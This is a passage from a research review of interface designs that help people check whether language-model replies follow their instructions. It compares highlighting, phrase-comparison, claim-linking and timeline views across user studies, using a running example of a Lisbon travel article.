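| Terms, only doubtful ones coloured | 4.88 (higher) | 4.44 |
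| Terms with numbers | 4.32 | 3.57 (lower) |

("Higher" and "lower" mark statistically significant differences from no markup.)

Colouring every phrase was the most popular design. When people in the second experiment ranked all six designs and the plain version together, its average rank was 2.56, and the next best was 3.56. But the table only partly supports the paper's claim that this design made checking easier, because the second experiment found no significant difference from plain text. The evidence against marking single terms with numbers is clearer. Do and colleagues suggest that the amount of markup explains the change between experiments, as the first answer had 10 marked terms and the later ones had 17 and 39.

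These results are participants' opinions of the designs. Participants did not have to find any errors, and they saw no wrong highlights because the researchers wrote the errors into the answers and derived the scores from them. A judge model's highlights would sometimes be wrong, and people might then like them less.

The trust ratings are harder to interpret. In eleven of the twelve comparisons, people trusted the AI system more with markup than without, even though the first answer was half wrong. Do and colleagues argue that the markup helped people adjust their trust in the right direction. People who at first thought the answer was inaccurate came to trust the system more once they saw that it flagged its errors, and those who thought it was accurate came to trust it less. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer was accurate. Groups chosen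 for unusually high or low first ratings also tend to move towards the middle when they rate again, so this pattern could appear even if the markup had no such effect.

### When there are no words to highlight

All of these designs colour words in the reply, so they have nothing to colour when the pragmatic boss wants research and the draft contains none.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that food scientists can use to check answers that a language model bases on a database of foods, chemicals and diseases. The first prototype had a table beside the chat that listed the terms the system had recognized in the question. When someone asked why spinach is good for gout, the table listed gout but not spinach. The missing row was the only sign that the system had never looked spinach up, and people can easily overlook such a gap. Lee and colleagues conclude from their studies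 that people cannot verify information that is absent from both the retrieved evidence and their own knowledge.

A chat interface that tracks instructions can reveal omissions more easily because it keeps a list of what the reply should contain. OnGoal attaches its yellow mark to the instruction, so the mark appears even when the reply has no relevant words. This is the simplest remedy, but people have used it only as part of the whole OnGoal interface, so the study's results don't establish whether the yellow marks helped them notice omissions.

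OnGoal also highlights text for ignored instructions. It colours the judge's quotation yellow, but it isn't clear whether a yellow sentence is the closest the draft came to following the instruction or a place where the draft should have followed it. One participant complained that the judge treated some evidence as satisfying a goal and "some of the same" as ignoring it. The display would be more accurate if it left the text unhighlighted and stated in the panel that the judge found nothing relevant.

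Another remedy is a note where the missing content belongs. If the writer asked for the article to end with a packing list, a grey line after the last paragraph could read "packing list missing". This works when the instruction implies a place. A request for research could apply to any of a dozen sentences, so a judge's choice of one would be arbitrary, and a request for a formal tone has no single place. The OnGoal study didn't include such notes, and Do and colleagues tested only markup on words that were present.

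A third remedy is to link each instruction to the words that answer it. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) prompts a model to do something similar with facts. The model repeats the user's question with the key facts tagged, then tags the parts of its answer that use each fact. The interface turns the tags into coloured highlights. In one example, a maths problem states that three of its four variables are zero, and an ordinary reply overlooks this. Linked colours would make it easy to see when a fact is highlighted in the question but not in the answer. OnGoal could add linked highlights too, since it already stores the phrase behind each instruction. Nguyen and colleagues tested linked highlights on people, but they measured whether people could tell right answers from wrong ones, not whether they noticed an omission.

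For countable things, the interface could simply give the count. "Sources cited: 0" is hard to misread.

### Whether people look where the colours point

In *Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied work much closer to the Lisbon task. Twenty-six creative professionals, including journalists, filmmakers and game writers, developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from 162 research documents. Each person spent 20 minutes with a basic version that had numbered citation badges, and 20 minutes with a version that also underlined each quotation in green if it closely matched its source, yellow if it partly matched, and red if it barely matched. Clicking an underlined quotation opened the source at the right place.

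On average, people moved the mouse over citations 3.46 times with the basic version and 21.35 times with the underlines. This sixfold difference probably overstates the increase in checking. Of the 555 hovers in the underlined version, 525 were on the underlines, which the basic version didn't have, and hovers on the badges fell from about 90 to 30. Underlined quotations also cover more of the page than badges do, so the mouse will cross them more often by accident.

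Other measures suggest a smaller effect. The number of people who opened at least one source rose from 11 to 17. The average number of times they opened one rose from 1.77 to 2.58, though this increase could be due to chance. The number of times people looked at a source for under 30 seconds increased significantly, from 0.35 to 1.31 per person.

The colours seem to have directed attention. Among the 18 people who hovered over both kinds of underline, each low-confidence underline got 3.24 hovers on average and each high-confidence one got 0.86. The extra attention was worthwhile, because the researchers later reviewed all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were faulty, mostly because the model had invented them or attributed them to the wrong source.

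The warnings were this accurate because an ordinary program compared each quotation with the source text. A judge model assessing tone would raise many more false alarms, and people might stop looking at the warnings. Text matching would still be useful in OnGoal, which relies on its judge to quote the reply exactly. In the storytelling study, the model was told to quote word for word but still invented or misattributed at least 73 of 1,340 quotations. Quoting from one short reply is easier, but if a judge misquotes, the interface has no matching words to highlight and should report the mismatch instead of showing an unsupported verdict.

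People trusted the assistant more with the underlines (5.11 out of 7, versus 4.58 without them), but didn't find checking any easier. Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether participants caught more of the faulty quotations, so it's unclear whether the higher trust was deserved. The version with underlines also had clickable quotations and a 3D map of the documents, though only six people used the map.

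### Do highlights inform people or persuade them?

A highlight can save someone from rereading a whole reply, but it can also make the reply look as if someone has already checked it. Three experiments measured how often people accepted right and wrong answers from an AI, so their results can separate these effects. All three used questions with a correct answer, so applying the results to instructions is an inference. A writer checking a draft against their own instructions may be harder to sway than someone checking a fact.

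The largest study, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), tested warnings about doubtful words. In it, 400 people recruited online answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice on the logic questions to be right about half the time.

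One group saw highlights on the tokens (words or parts of words) to which GPT-4o had given low probabilities. Strong red marked tokens with a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those between about 37% and 61%. These probabilities measure how predictable a word was, not whether the claim is true. A model may split the probability between "big" and "large" but give a high probability to a false date.

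To measure *overreliance*, which means accepting what a system says when it is wrong, the researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. Their summary measure is

$$\text{appropriate reliance ratio} = \frac{\text{share of good advice followed}}{\text{share of bad advice followed}}$$

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. On the logic questions, the highlights significantly reduced how often people followed bad advice. People also followed good advice somewhat less often, although that drop could be due to chance, and the ratio didn't improve significantly. On the jars, the highlights made people less willing to adopt even good advice in full. Highlighting also lowered people's opinions of the advice.

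The only intervention that significantly improved the ratio was a fixed sentence reminding people to verify the information, and it worked only on the logic questions. However, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Bo and colleagues themselves expect people to tune out a warning that never changes.

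Nguyen and colleagues tested the opposite kind of highlight, which marks the facts an answer relies on. They asked 63 students to each judge ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw all their answers with highlights, and the others saw the same kinds of answer with the highlights removed.

The highlights cut the average time from 62.4 to 47.3 seconds. With highlights, students recognized right answers slightly more often (84.5% against 78.8%) but wrong answers much less often (54.8% against 72.2%). The gain on right answers is small compared with the variation between students and could easily be due to chance, which is a less likely explanation for the loss on wrong answers.

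Nguyen and colleagues point out that models are usually right, so highlights could still improve accuracy overall. If *c* is the share of answers that are right, the change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is

$$5.7\,c - 17.4\,(1-c)$$

Highlights raise overall accuracy when more than about 75% of answers are right. Suppose that 90 of 100 replies follow an instruction and 10 break it. At the rates in this experiment, a user would judge about 82 replies correctly with highlights and 78 without, but would catch only 5.5 of the 10 violations instead of 7.2. That is a bad tradeoff for a display meant to expose violations.

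Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three kinds of supporting information. They asked 162 people to each check 15 details, such as a study's location or main finding, that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that a keyword-based search had picked as most relevant. A third saw a language model's explanation of why the detail was right.

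Overall accuracy hardly differed: 85.7% with the full article, 83.1% with paragraphs and 80.8% with explanations. But people accepted 86.5% of the answers when they saw explanations, compared with 71.5% for the full article and 64.7% for paragraphs, when the correct figure was about 70%. These two sets of figures are enough to estimate how many errors each group caught. Accepting a right answer adds equally to accuracy and to acceptance, so any difference between the two must come from the wrong answers. With 30% of answers wrong, the share of errors caught is

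$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance}}{0.3}\right)$$

This gives about 74% with the full article, 81% with paragraphs and 40% with explanations. The table compares these estimates with the results for highlights. Its last column shows a version of the reliance ratio, which is the share of right answers accepted divided by the share of wrong answers accepted.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
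|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Arithmetic and reading answers** | | | | |
| Plain text | 62 s | 79% | 28% | 2.8 |
| Supporting facts highlighted | 47 s | 84% | 45% | 1.9 |
| **Details from news articles** | | | | |
| Full article | 46 s | 91% | 26% | 3.5 |
| Relevant paragraphs | 33 s | 84% | 19% | 4.4 |
| Model's explanation | 25 s | 98% | 60% | 1.6 |

(The times for news articles cover only answers that people judged correctly.)

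People given the relevant paragraphs worked faster than those given the full article and apparently caught at least as many errors. They also rejected more correct answers, so their overall accuracy was no better. The explanations were the fastest to use but did the most harm.

However, the explanations in this experiment were unusually one-sided. Irons and colleagues prompted the model to justify each answer, while telling participants that a different AI would check whether the answer was correct. The model still objected to some of the wrong answers. OnGoal's judge chooses its own verdict, so its explanations should be less biased. But if it wrongly decides that a draft is formal enough, its explanation will support that mistake. Blanchard and colleagues describe another large experiment in which explanations also increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas links to sources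 were associated with less overreliance.

For short facts such as a place name, the three kinds of support led to similar accuracy. But the explanations lowered accuracy on lists and summaries, which people had to check against several parts of the article. Most of the two bosses' demands also require broader checking. For example, "engage storytelling and emotional appeal" concerns the whole draft.

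The highlighting experiments suggest that people accept more of a model's output when highlights mark support for it and less when they mark doubt. Neither kind of highlight clearly made people better at telling correct output from incorrect output. A green highlight in OnGoal marks support, because the judge has picked out the words that best support its verdict that the draft complies. A red highlight marks doubt, so a mistaken one is more likely to prompt an unnecessary edit than to hide a violation.

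The OnGoal study contains a hint of this. After each reply, participants rated whether it satisfied one of the six demands, chosen at random. OnGoal users rated the demand as satisfied more often than people with the plain chat did. Yet the judge confirmed about the same number of demands in both groups (3.7 and 3.8), so the replies were probably no better. OnGoal users were also more confident in their answers when they agreed with the judge's verdict (4.7 out of 5) than when they disagreed (3.5). People with the plain chat, who couldn't see the verdicts, averaged 4.2 either way.

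A more favourable interpretation is that some participants changed a "no" to a "yes" because the highlights showed them something they had missed. One said that the reply "does have examples that changes my mind". The highlights may have alerted these participants to good evidence, or persuaded them to accept a weak example the judge had picked. Coscia and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent assessment of the articles. Not everyone gave in, as another participant talked of "fighting the LLM for what I wanted".

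The objection that highlights persuade more than they inform therefore holds for highlights that support an answer, and even more for written explanations. It doesn't apply to relevant passages that people read and judge for themselves, or to warnings as accurate as those in the storytelling study, although nobody has shown that those warnings helped people catch errors.

### Choices that the results favour

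The results favour displays that mark phrases rather than single words and use colour rather than numbers. Some colour-blind people have trouble telling red from green, as Do and colleagues acknowledge, so each mark should also have its own shape.

It is harder to say whether to highlight everything or only problems. People preferred to see everything coloured, but they were rating designs whose colours were always right. The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is a reason to use green highlights sparingly, because it measured errors rather than preferences. A reasonable compromise is to keep a mark below the reply for every instruction, so that the writer can see what the judge checked. The interface would then highlight text automatically only for reliable warnings, and show green highlights only when the writer clicks.

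When the writer clicks, the interface should show the quoted words before the explanation. OnGoal opens both together, and because the explanation is quicker to read, the writer may decide from it before looking at the draft. An ignored instruction leaves no words to highlight, so it needs a mark outside the text and a plain statement that the judge found nothing. This recommendation is an inference, since none of these experiments measured whether people notice omissions.

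Green marks remain the hardest part, because a violation the judge missed looks the same as success. Irons and colleagues suggest giving reasons both for and against an answer, which has shown promise in fact-checking but doesn't eliminate overreliance. A chat interface could apply this idea by highlighting the sentence that comes closest to breaking the instruction, even when the verdict is green. For "use formal and technical language", that might be the chattiest sentence in the draft. If the writer thinks the pragmatic boss would accept that sentence, the rest is probably fine.

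## Comparing phrases across replies

*Phrase comparison* marks wording that several replies share or that only one contains. It shows how replies differ, whereas highlights inside one reply can only show where that reply follows or breaks an instruction. A writer could use it to see that the opening of the Lisbon article barely changed after a request for more imagery, or that the visitor statistics from the first draft are missing from the fourth. If a prompt says to leave out prices and one reply in ten includes them, the comparison makes that reply stand out. A writer who generates only one reply will probably get one without prices and conclude that the prompt works.

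Some patterns are visible only when a user compares several replies. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows a set of short biographies that a model wrote for a made-up historical figure. In most of them, the figure is called Elara. Each biography is fine by itself, but a user who had asked for an original name would want to know that the model keeps using the same one.

### Three openings for the Lisbon article

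Suppose the first draft opens with the two sentences in the top row below. The writer asks for more imagery and gets draft 2, then repeats the request and gets draft 3. The writer wants to keep the sentence about Tram 28 because it is meant for the pragmatic boss.

| Draft | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lisbon is a city of seven hills and yellow trams. | Tram 28 runs from Martim Moniz to Campo de Ourique. |
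| 2 | Lisbon is a charming city of seven hills and yellow trams. | Tram 28 runs from Martim Moniz to Campo de Ourique. |
| 3 | At dusk, yellow trams climb the hills like lanterns on a string. | Tram 28 runs from Martim Moniz to Campo de Ourique. |

Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, measure how alike two sentences are by counting the words they share. If |*X* in *Y*| is the number of words in sentence *X* that also appear in sentence *Y*, and |*X*| is the number of words in *X*, then

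$$\text{similarity}(X, Y) = \frac{|X \text{ in } Y| + |Y \text{ in } X|}{|X| + |Y|}$$

Draft 2 adds only "charming" to the first sentence, so the two versions have 10 and 11 words and share 10. Drafts 2 and 3 share only "a", "hills", "yellow" and "trams".

| Drafts compared | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | (10 + 10) / (10 + 11) = 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 2 and 3 | (4 + 4) / (11 + 12) = 0.35 | 1.00 |

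Between drafts 1 and 2, the sentence that should have changed scores 0.95 and the sentence that should have stayed the same scores 1.00. No cut-off on the score can separate a stuck model from a consistent one. The writer has to check which text the latest request was about. If that text has barely changed, the model is stuck, whereas unchanged text elsewhere is probably what the writer wants.

A low score doesn't show success either. "Visitors should book hotels early" shares no words with any of the three openings but contains no imagery.

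### Marking repeated and unusual wording

Gero and colleagues interviewed eight people who work with language models, including doctors, start-up founders and artists. All eight read replies by hand. Many pasted replies into spreadsheets, and one founder printed a thousand and read every one. The researchers therefore designed a tool for viewing tens to hundreds of replies at once. It keeps all the text on the page and uses colour to show how the replies relate.

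The *exact matches* feature finds repeated strings of words in five steps:

1. For each pair of replies, find the longest string of text that appears in both.
2. Split any string that crosses from one sentence into the next.
3. Discard strings of fewer than three words.
4. Count how many replies contain each string, then rank the strings by length (with a weight of 0.75) and by number of replies (with a weight of 1).
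5. Keep the top 12 strings, or half as many strings as there are replies if that is fewer, and give each one its own colour.

In the first two Lisbon openings, the longest shared string starts at "city of seven hills" and runs to the end of the tram sentence. Splitting it gives "city of seven hills and yellow trams" and the whole tram sentence. The tram sentence ranks first because it is longer and appears in all three drafts. With three replies, the limit is 1.5 strings, which presumably means one. So the feature would colour the sentence the writer wants to keep and leave the stuck phrase plain. The feature suits a large set of replies much better than a short conversation.

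The *unique words* feature does the opposite, using a standard measure called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency). In its usual form, the score of word *w* in reply *d* is

$$\text{tf-idf}(w, d) = \text{tf}(w, d) \times \log\frac{N}{n_w}$$

where tf(*w*, *d*) is how often the word appears in that reply, *N* is the number of replies, and *n*<sub>w</sub> is the number of replies that contain the word. A word that appears in every reply scores zero, because log 1 = 0. The tool first removes *stop words*, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", then highlights the five highest-scoring words in each reply. In draft 2 the top word would be "charming", the only one that the other two openings lack. That is an accurate summary of how little the model did with the request.

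### Grouping sentences that do the same job

*Positional Diction Clustering* is Gero and colleagues' own method. It looks for sentences in different replies that use similar words and come at a similar point, such as the opening sentences of several emails. It works as follows:

1. Split every reply into sentences and put each sentence in its own group.
2. Calculate the word similarity of every pair of sentences, and go through the pairs from most to least similar.
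3. Consider merging the two sentences' groups if 1.5 × word similarity + position similarity is above 1.2.
4. Merge them only if at least 70% of the sentences in the new group would come from different replies.

Position similarity compares how far into its reply each sentence appears. If it runs from 0 to 1, two sentences at the same point need a word similarity of only about 0.13 to qualify, while two at opposite ends need more than 0.8. All three Lisbon openings would therefore join one group, even though the third is mostly worded differently (1.5 × 0.35 + 1 = 1.52). The 70% rule stops a repetitive reply from filling a group with its own sentences. A group of four sentences from three replies would pass (75%), but five sentences from those replies would not (60%).

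A sentence with no counterpart in the other replies stays in a group of one. These sentences are perhaps the most useful to someone checking whether a model followed instructions, because a departure that occurs in only one reply would often be among them.

The tool can show the groups in two layouts. The *grid* layout places whole replies side by side and gives all the sentences in a group the same colour. Users choose what the rows and columns stand for, such as different models or different versions of a prompt. The *interleaved* layout lists each group's sentences one under another, with a coloured square showing which model or prompt each came from. It greys out any word that matches the word in the same place in the line above, so that the differences stand out.

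Small differences in wording or punctuation can disrupt the greying. In draft 2, "charming" is the fourth word and shifts every later word by one place. The interleaved layout would grey out only "Lisbon is a", making a nearly unchanged sentence look mostly new. Punctuation caused a similar problem in the prototype, which treated "Once," and "Once" as different words. Gero and colleagues do not believe this significantly affected their results. A version for checking drafts should align the sentences first, so that one added word doesn't hide the repetition after it.

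### A missing "not"

Shared wording can also make a serious change look trivial. Suppose the writer has told the model to advise readers against renting a car. Draft 4 says, "Visitors should not rent a car to explore the old town." Draft 5 says, "Visitors should rent a car to explore the old town." The sentences have 11 and 10 words and share 10, so their similarity is 20/21, or 0.95. The two openings that differ only by "charming" have the same score, but here draft 5 reverses the recommendation and breaks the instruction.

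None of the features would draw attention to the error. Exact matches could colour "rent a car to explore the old town" in both drafts, which would suggest that they give the same advice. The unique words feature could not mark the error in draft 5, because the error is a missing word. It might not mark "not" in draft 4 either, since many standard stop-word lists include it. Positional Diction Clustering would give both sentences the same colour.

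That shared colour could even discourage careful reading. One participant in Gero and colleagues' study said of seeing a highlighted sentence similar to an earlier one, "I didn't read the sentence completely". Skipping familiar sentences saves time when getting an overview of 50 replies, but it is risky when checking whether a draft still follows an instruction.

A word-by-word comparison, like the one that shows edits in a word processor, would mark only "not" in these two sentences. *LLMbench* (2026), a tool for closely reading two replies side by side, includes such a view. The comparison works best when the drafts are nearly the same. Between drafts 2 and 3 of the Lisbon opening, it would mark most of the sentence, so the writer would do better to read both versions.

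A judge model is more likely to catch the lost "not" because it compares the sentence with the instruction instead of with another sentence. Phrase comparison can therefore supplement verdicts but can't replace them.

### OnGoal's three comparison modes

Coscia and colleagues adapted some of these ideas for use within one conversation. When the user clicks an instruction in OnGoal's side panel, the chat shows only the replies that OnGoal has evaluated against it. The user can then switch between three kinds of highlighting:

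| Mode | How OnGoal chooses the text | What it could show in the Lisbon article |
|---|---|---|
| Key phrases | GPT-4o copies out the phrases that best capture each reply's main topics, and OnGoal marks the shared and unique ones | "Yellow trams" in every draft, "visitor statistics" in only one |
| Similar sentences | OnGoal finds the pairs of sentences closest in meaning | The same opening in drafts 1 and 2 |
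| Unique sentences | OnGoal finds the sentences least similar, on average, to all the others | A sudden paragraph about hotel prices |

For the two sentence modes, a model turns each sentence into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. OnGoal compares the embeddings *u* and *v* of two sentences using *cosine similarity*:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

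The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. To find unique sentences among *n* sentences, OnGoal averages each one's similarity to the rest:

$$\text{average similarity of sentence } i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \cos(u_i, u_j)$$

Embeddings can match sentences that share few words. "The number 28 tram links Martim Moniz with Campo de Ourique" should score as similar to the original tram sentence, so the writer could see that the rewrite kept the fact. But embeddings often place a sentence and its negation close together, so OnGoal could well present the two sentences about renting a car as similar.

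The modes also rank sentences without requiring a minimum difference, at least as Coscia and colleagues describe them. Some sentence always has the lowest average, even when the drafts are nearly identical, so the user may look for a meaningful departure that isn't there.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison does not depend on the instruction the user clicked. The prompt for key phrases contains only the reply, and the embeddings represent only its sentences. In the two-boss task, OnGoal evaluated every reply against all six demands. The comparison highlights should therefore have been the same whether a participant clicked "include rich imagery" or "prefer facts over figurative language".

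OnGoal could address this by comparing the passages its judge quotes as evidence instead of whole replies. If the judge quotes the same sentence as evidence of imagery before and after the writer asks for more, the model is probably failing to follow that instruction. If the passage quoted for "build credibility through research" disappears, the new reply may have dropped a source. OnGoal already stores these quotations, so the change would be fairly simple, but nobody has tested it.

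Some OnGoal users did use the sentence modes to distinguish helpful consistency from repetition, though Coscia and colleagues didn't test these modes separately.

Comparing words is also an indirect way to compare tone, and most of the two bosses' demands are about tone. *Visual Fingerprints for LLM Generation Comparison* (2026) proposes comparing sets of replies by their topics, communication styles and structural formats. Such a display could show that the drafts are becoming more formal even when they share few phrases. It is designed to show what is typical of a set of replies, so the writer would still need another way to find the offending sentence.

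### Nine emails and fifty replies

Gero and colleagues tested their features with 24 graduate students. Each student used the new interface and a plain list in which they could collapse groups of replies. All the replies on screen answered the same prompt or close variations of it, so no student was checking whether a model had responded to a follow-up request.

This difference affects what repetition means. When a model answers the same prompt 50 times, repeated wording shows what it tends to write. In a conversation, the model can see its previous draft, and if the user asked for only a small edit, most of the text should stay the same. The study is good evidence about comparing replies in general, but only indirect evidence about catching violations during a chat.

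In the first task, students saw nine rewrites of an email, such as a request for a letter of recommendation. They chose the one closest to what they would send and then edited it. The new interface had no clear benefit. Students took about as long with either interface, were about equally willing to send their final emails, and had no clear overall preference. Each email was under 100 words, so students could read all nine in a few minutes. Some liked seeing them all at once, while one found the grid "too much information".

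In the second task, students compared 25 replies from GPT-3.5 with 25 from GPT-4 and listed as many differences between the models as they could in ten minutes. They listed more differences with the new interface than with the plain list (p < 0.01), and most found it easier and less overwhelming. They also worked longer with it, for an average of 9.7 minutes compared with 8.8. Students who spent longer tended to list more differences, so the extra time may explain some of the increase. Gero and colleagues suggest that the interface kept people engaged, which would be a benefit in itself, since some people in the pilot wanted to give up after about eight minutes.

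The researchers counted the differences students wrote down but don't report checking whether each one was real. A student who noticed a pattern in three replies and attributed it to the whole model would have received credit. For someone looking for violations, such mistakes would be false alarms.

Students' opinions of the features in the second task varied:

| Feature | How students rated it | What they used it for |
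|---|---|---|
| Positional Diction Clustering, grid layout | Most popular and most used | Skipping repeated sentences and seeing how replies were organized |
| Positional Diction Clustering, interleaved layout | Joint second | Finding suggestions that only one model made |
| Exact matches | Joint second | Judging how varied a model's replies were |
| Unique words | Least popular | No student mentioned a use in the interviews |

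One student also looked at the sentences the grid left uncoloured and took each to be "probably a unique thing". This is a sensible way to look for one-off departures, but it depends on the method grouping all the ordinary sentences correctly. The groups sometimes grew so large that it was unclear why two sentences belonged together.

The two tasks differed in more than the number of replies, so the study doesn't show how many replies someone needs before comparison features become useful. But Gero and colleagues observed that people can usually read fewer than ten with little support. Participants in the OnGoal study averaged three to five turns, well below ten, though five-paragraph articles take much longer to read than short emails. A writer with four drafts may get more from a word-by-word comparison of the last two than from a display built for 50.

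Reif and colleagues tested a more compressed display. Their tool, GROVE, merges many replies into one diagram. Each reply is a path that joins the others where the wording is the same and branches off where it differs. They compared the diagram with a plain list in three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants. People were more accurate with the diagram when judging which of two sets of replies was more varied, but more accurate with the list when identifying specific differences or understanding a single set. Finding a violation usually requires noticing details, so this result favours keeping the full text in view.

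### Eight cases from people's own work

Gero and colleagues also ran eight case studies in which people brought their own tasks, from poetry to trademark law. Participants viewed between 20 and 100 replies at once, and typical replies ranged from about 50 to 500 words.

The case most relevant to violations involved a participant who was designing a prompt for giving feedback on journalism. She planned to use it in a web application, where a bad reply would break later steps. After looking at 50 replies, she noticed that the prompt had failed once. She had been reluctant to look at so many and might easily have missed the problem with a smaller set. If a prompt fails 2% of the time, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* replies is

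$$1 - 0.98^n$$

The chance of seeing at least one failure is about 10% for someone who reads five replies and 64% for someone who reads 50, so even the second reader would miss the problem about a third of the time. The paper doesn't credit any particular highlighting feature with the discovery. Viewing many replies together may have been enough.

Other cases show where the features worked and where they didn't:

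- **A historian** looked at replies from Falcon 7B, an older open-weight model, which repeated whole sentences. Exact matches coloured the repeated text, so the unusual replies stood out. GPT-4 repeated itself far less on the same prompt.
- **A creative writer** asked a model to imitate characters such as the philosopher Hegel. When the replies for a character shared many colours in the grid, the writer concluded that the model had a consistent voice for that character.
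- **Another creative writer** generated poems and story continuations. They varied so much that the grid coloured nothing.
- **A participant working on trademark law** found that a single adjective could change the legal meaning of otherwise similar sentences. She used the groups to find these small differences, but needed to see each sentence in its original reply to interpret it.

In the trademark case, grouping similar sentences helped the user spot a crucial word, but she knew what kind of difference mattered and read the sentences in each group closely. Someone who uses colour to decide what to skip could miss the same word.

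For most participants, the matching phrases tended to be stock wording such as "However, it is important to note". Several people wanted to ignore such phrases or search for something specific. A chat interface that already has a list of instructions could use that list to choose better search terms. For the pragmatic boss, the interface could compare numbers and sources across the drafts and ignore the connecting phrases.

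### Linking matching claims in two replies

Two replies can make the same point in different words and in a different order. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing the claims in two replies. GPT-4 splits each reply into short statements, each containing one piece of information. The interface then shows the two lists side by side, fades statements less relevant to the user's question, and draws lines between statements with similar embeddings. A keyword on each connecting line summarizes what the linked statements have in common, and users can still read the original replies.

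This could help the writer notice a lost fact. If draft 3 includes the number of people who visited Lisbon last year and draft 4 doesn't, no line will connect that claim to draft 4. Short linked statements could also make a missing "not" easier to see, because fewer words surround it. Neither use was part of the study.

Shi and colleagues designed DxHF for people who choose the better of two replies to provide training data for a model. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) lists DxHF's output as a simple preference for one reply or the other. Users don't state an instruction or correct a reply.

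In the main study, 160 people recruited online each made ten choices, five with DxHF and five with ordinary text. A choice counted as accurate if it matched the preference recorded in an existing dataset. Accuracy was 66.3% with DxHF and 61.6% with ordinary text, a difference of 4.7 percentage points (p = 0.03). The difference was 6.4 points when the researchers left out ratings of complete certainty. The improvement is worthwhile, but both results are fairly low, since guessing would give 50%. People may reasonably disagree about which reply is more helpful, so a choice that doesn't match the dataset is not the same as a missed violation.

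DxHF also took an average of 18 seconds longer per choice, and some participants thought the extra detail was unnecessary for simple questions. By contrast, people in a user study of *LLMartini* (2025) finished faster than with conventional methods. LLMartini aligns and highlights replies from several models so users can combine them. But combining good passages is a different task from checking every claim, and for a writer with a demanding boss, catching a lost source would be worth an extra 18 seconds.

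A smaller study with 36 people tested which parts of DxHF helped. Each person made three choices with each version:

| Version | Accuracy | Correct choices out of 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 72 |
| Without links between claims | 65.7% | 71 |
| Without fading by relevance | 63.0% | 68 |

(The last column is calculated from the percentages and the number of choices.) The links, the part that compares the replies, made a difference of one choice in 108. Participants rated the full version as more useful, and some said the links helped them find matching points, but the study provides almost no evidence that the links made their choices more accurate. The benefit in the main study could have come mostly from splitting the text into short claims and fading the less relevant ones.

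Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is poorly suited to judging the tone, style or coherence of a whole text. One participant also warned that the analysis could mislead someone who used it without also reading the full replies. For the Lisbon article, linked claims would therefore be most useful for the pragmatic boss's facts and sources. They would help the creative boss little, because breaking "lanterns on a string" into factual claims removes most of the imagery.

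## Showing the whole conversation on a timeline

A *timeline view* sits beside the chat and shows how verdicts or behaviour scores change from turn to turn. Comparing the last two Lisbon drafts can show the writer that the visitor statistics are missing. A timeline can also show that they disappeared in the third draft, when the writer asked for a shorter article.

People who check only the first and last replies can miss a problem. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) reports drift in 455 of 4,338 labelled turns by a voice assistant for older adults. Those turns were spread over 160 of the 449 sessions, and an episode of drift lasted about two turns on average. In five of the six types of session, drift was rare at the start and most common in the later middle. In physical wellness sessions, it rose from 3% of turns in the first tenth to 38% between 60% and 70%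 of the way through. Writing chats may well drift at other points, since one of Kruthof's models had usually stretched or broken a constraint by the second turn.

### OnGoal's views of the history

OnGoal's side panel has three tabs. The *goals* tab holds the current list of instructions, and the other two show how the list and the verdicts have changed. The *timeline* tab is a flow diagram that runs from top to bottom, with three rows for each turn:

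| Row | What it contains | What the lines show |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred | Instructions that GPT-4o found in the user's latest message | Older instructions carrying on from the turn above |
| Merged | The updated list | Which instructions GPT-4o combined, replaced or kept |
| Judged | A tick for confirmed, a cross for contradicted, a "no" sign for ignored | Which instruction each verdict belongs to |

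The *events* tab lists the same steps in words, grouped by turn. In both tabs, clicking a numbered icon scrolls the chat to the matching message.

Clicking an instruction in the goals tab filters the chat to the replies judged against it and highlights the judge's evidence in each one. The side panel then lists the verdicts, and clicking a verdict scrolls to its reply. For "build credibility through research", the writer could read the quoted passages from four drafts in a row without searching the rest of the text.

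### Four turns of the Lisbon article

Suppose the writer locks both bosses' demands about language, so that GPT-4o can't merge them, and then sends four messages:

1. "Write five paragraphs about a weekend in Lisbon. Cite visitor statistics and add detail about the trams."
2. "Make it more formal."
3. "Make it shorter and friendlier."
4. "Make it more formal again."

The verdicts might look like this:

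| Instruction | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cite visitor statistics | Confirmed | Confirmed | Ignored | Ignored |
| Use conversational language | Confirmed | Contradicted | Confirmed | Contradicted |
| Use formal and technical language | Contradicted | Confirmed | Contradicted | Confirmed |
| Add detail about the trams | Confirmed | Confirmed | Replaced | |
| Make it shorter | | | Confirmed | Confirmed |

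(The table leaves out the number of paragraphs and the requests about tone, which OnGoal would also list.)

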